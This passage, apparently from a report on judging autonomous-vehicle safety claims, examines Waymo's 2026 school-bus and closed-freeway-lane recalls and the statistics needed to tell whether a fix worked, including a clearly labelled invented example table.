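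Cars continued to pass school buses. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account of one case. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up children. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

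The November fix may have worked as intended here, since the car did stop and wait, but the failure then happened for a different reason. Engineers can truthfully report that they have removed one cause of a failure mode while the failure mode remains. The incident also shows that remote assistance can fail even when the car detects that it needs help.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal review of whether a recall fixed the problem, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the date Waymo gave for completing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Austin's school district had recorded 19 violations, including one in which a car moved off while a student was crossing the street, and schools in Atlanta had recorded six. NHTSA will also assess what caused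 the later incidents.

Waymo replied that it has had no school bus citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) rightly points out that NHTSA's query is not a finding that the fix failed.

### How to tell whether the fix worked

That most incidents came after the fix is weaker evidence against it than it may seem. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished installing the fix, and nearly a year then passed before the query. The fleet was also growing. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the first investigation, estimated it at 2,000 vehicles. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) reports that a recall about flooded roads covered 3,791 vehicles by May 2026.

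The following invented example uses fleet sizes in that range. In both versions, most incidents happen after the fix.

| | Before the fix | After a fix that helps | After a fix that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| School weeks | 9 | 30 | 30 |
| Vehicles | 2,500 | 3,500 | 3,500 |
| Vehicle-weeks | 22,500 | 105,000 | 105,000 |
| Buses passed illegally | 10 | 15 | 60 |
| Passes per 10,000 vehicle-weeks | 4.4 | 1.4 | 5.7 |
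| Share of all passes that came after the fix | – | 60% | 86% |

In the third column, the fix has cut the rate by 68%, even though 60% of the incidents came after it. In the last column, the rate has gone up. With these fleet sizes and dates, the share of incidents after the fix would have to reach about 82% before it suggested that the fix had made no difference. So if most incidents came after the fix, the rate could have either fallen or risen.

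A better measure would be the share of encounters with stopped school buses in which the cars passed illegally. Vehicle-weeks are only a rough substitute, because a car working near schools at eight in the morning meets far more school buses than one working at night. Reporting may also have changed, because school districts that had complained about Waymo probably watched its cars more closely afterwards. That would raise the number of reports even if the cars drove no differently.

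Waymo's citation figure has weaknesses too. It counts a violation only if someone notices it and issues a ticket, and Waymo's filing shows that the first known incident led to no citation. The months since March also include the summer holidays.

Even so, the figure is some evidence of improvement. Before the fix was complete, Waymo received 12 citations in about seven weeks. At that rate, two school weeks without a citation would happen only about 3% of the time, and the cars have now gone several school months without one. If enforcement has been equally strict, the system has improved a lot. But the November fix may not be the cause, because the period without citations began about four months later and excludes the January incident. Waymo may have made later changes to its software or to how it trains its assistants.

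The 12-day staged rollout was too short for citations to show whether the fix worked. If Waymo updated its cars at an even pace, the updated cars did about half of the fleet's driving during the rollout. Even if the fix had been useless, they would have received only about 1.4 citations on average, and none about a quarter of the time. Waymo probably had better evidence than citations, because its own monitoring detects incidents that nobody reports.

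A slower rollout would have allowed a clearer comparison, because the old and new versions would have met the same buses in the same weeks, but it would also have left unrepaired cars near schools for longer. With a failure this dangerous, a company should probably update every car quickly and then keep counting both passes and encounters for months. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 encounters without an illegal pass would show, with 95% confidence, that the cars illegally pass fewer than one stopped bus in 1,000. A fleet that met 100 stopped buses a day would need 30 school days to reach that number. The count should include illegal passes from every cause, because a count limited to the cause Waymo had repaired would leave out the January incident.

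This counting matters more as the fleet grows. Claims Journal has also carried reports that Waymo plans to expand to 20,000 vehicles. With about 4,500 in late 2026, the company would have to cut illegal passes per vehicle by more than three-quarters to keep the total from rising.

#### Why the crash rate cannot answer the question

Waymo's cars can crash far less often than human drivers even if the company has not fixed how they behave around school buses. None of the incidents in its recall filing caused a collision, so they added nothing to its crash figures. Suppose the fleet passed 100 stopped buses a year and one pass in 1,000 injured a child. That would add one injury every ten years to a record that already includes roughly 185 injury crashes, so the crash rate would look the same whether or not Waymo eliminated the failure.

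Conversely, repeated illegal passes are no reason to think that Waymo's overall crash figures are wrong. They are evidence about one entry in the cars' safety profile, a danger to children. Whether a lower crash total can make up for such a defect is a separate question ("Choosing the claim: guarantee, numerical limit or comparison").

Human drivers often pass school buses too, and five did so in Austin that morning. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often people do this. A lower rate for Waymo's cars would support the claim that they are safer than human drivers in this respect, but it would not show that the fix worked, because the cars might already have been better than people before the fix.

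### Closed freeway lanes

A second failure came back after a recall in 2026, this time on freeways. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and had new software on every driverless car by 29 June. The software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight than before relative to other hazards, and slow the cars inside them.

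The problem returned in the autumn. Rivers' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. A Waymo car also tried to overtake police officers who were slowing traffic across a freeway, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. AiSeek's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,500 robotaxis, suspends U.S. highway service after regulatory ban* (2026) adds that Waymo released an update on 6 November to reduce entries into closed lanes. If so, the three incidents on 9 November happened after another attempted fix.

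California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November. It told Paoletto that the cars were an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones despite corrective actions. Waymo then stopped using freeways everywhere. It had been offering freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

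On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, one concerning closed freeway lanes and the other concerning cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo had already updated its software to deal with hand signals but was still working on a permanent remedy for closed lanes. Rivers puts the number of vehicles at 4,488. Another press report gave 3,871, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. The earlier freeway recall gave the same number, so that figure may be out of date.

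Waymo says that none of the autumn incidents in closed lanes caused a collision or an injury, so an assessor who counted only crashes would have found no failures among them and let the fleet keep growing. There is good reason to count every entry into a closed lane as a failure, because people work behind the cones. By that count, the clean record would have ended in April.

Cars that share software can share mistakes, so seven entries on one day in May may be closer to one piece of evidence than to seven. Similarly, if 100 cars correctly avoid the same closure, they show that the software can handle that closure but little about whether it can handle the next one. The confidence horizon assumes that trips are independent, so a large fleet in a small area can accumulate a longer horizon than the evidence supports.

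The autumn incidents show that the June software had not removed the failure. It may still have made the failure rarer, but judging that requires knowing how many closures the cars met before and after the change.

Keeping the cars off freeways will stop them from entering closed freeway lanes, but it also moves some trips onto city streets and so changes the mix of driving that Waymo's crash rate covers. Suppose the cars have 0.5 crashes per million miles on freeways and 1.5 in the city, and used to do a fifth of their driving on freeways. Their overall rate was then 1.3. Without freeways it rises 15% to 1.5, although the cars drive no worse than before. Comparisons of crash rates from before and after November 2026 should therefore include only city driving.

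The restriction will remain until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026). It applies to Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing, as *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) explains. Waymo therefore appears to be free to test with a person at the wheel, which would return it to an earlier stage of release. To show that its cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, the company would need them to encounter about 3,000 different closures without entering one or needing the safety driver to intervene. At 50 new closures a day, that would take two months, provided the software didn't change.
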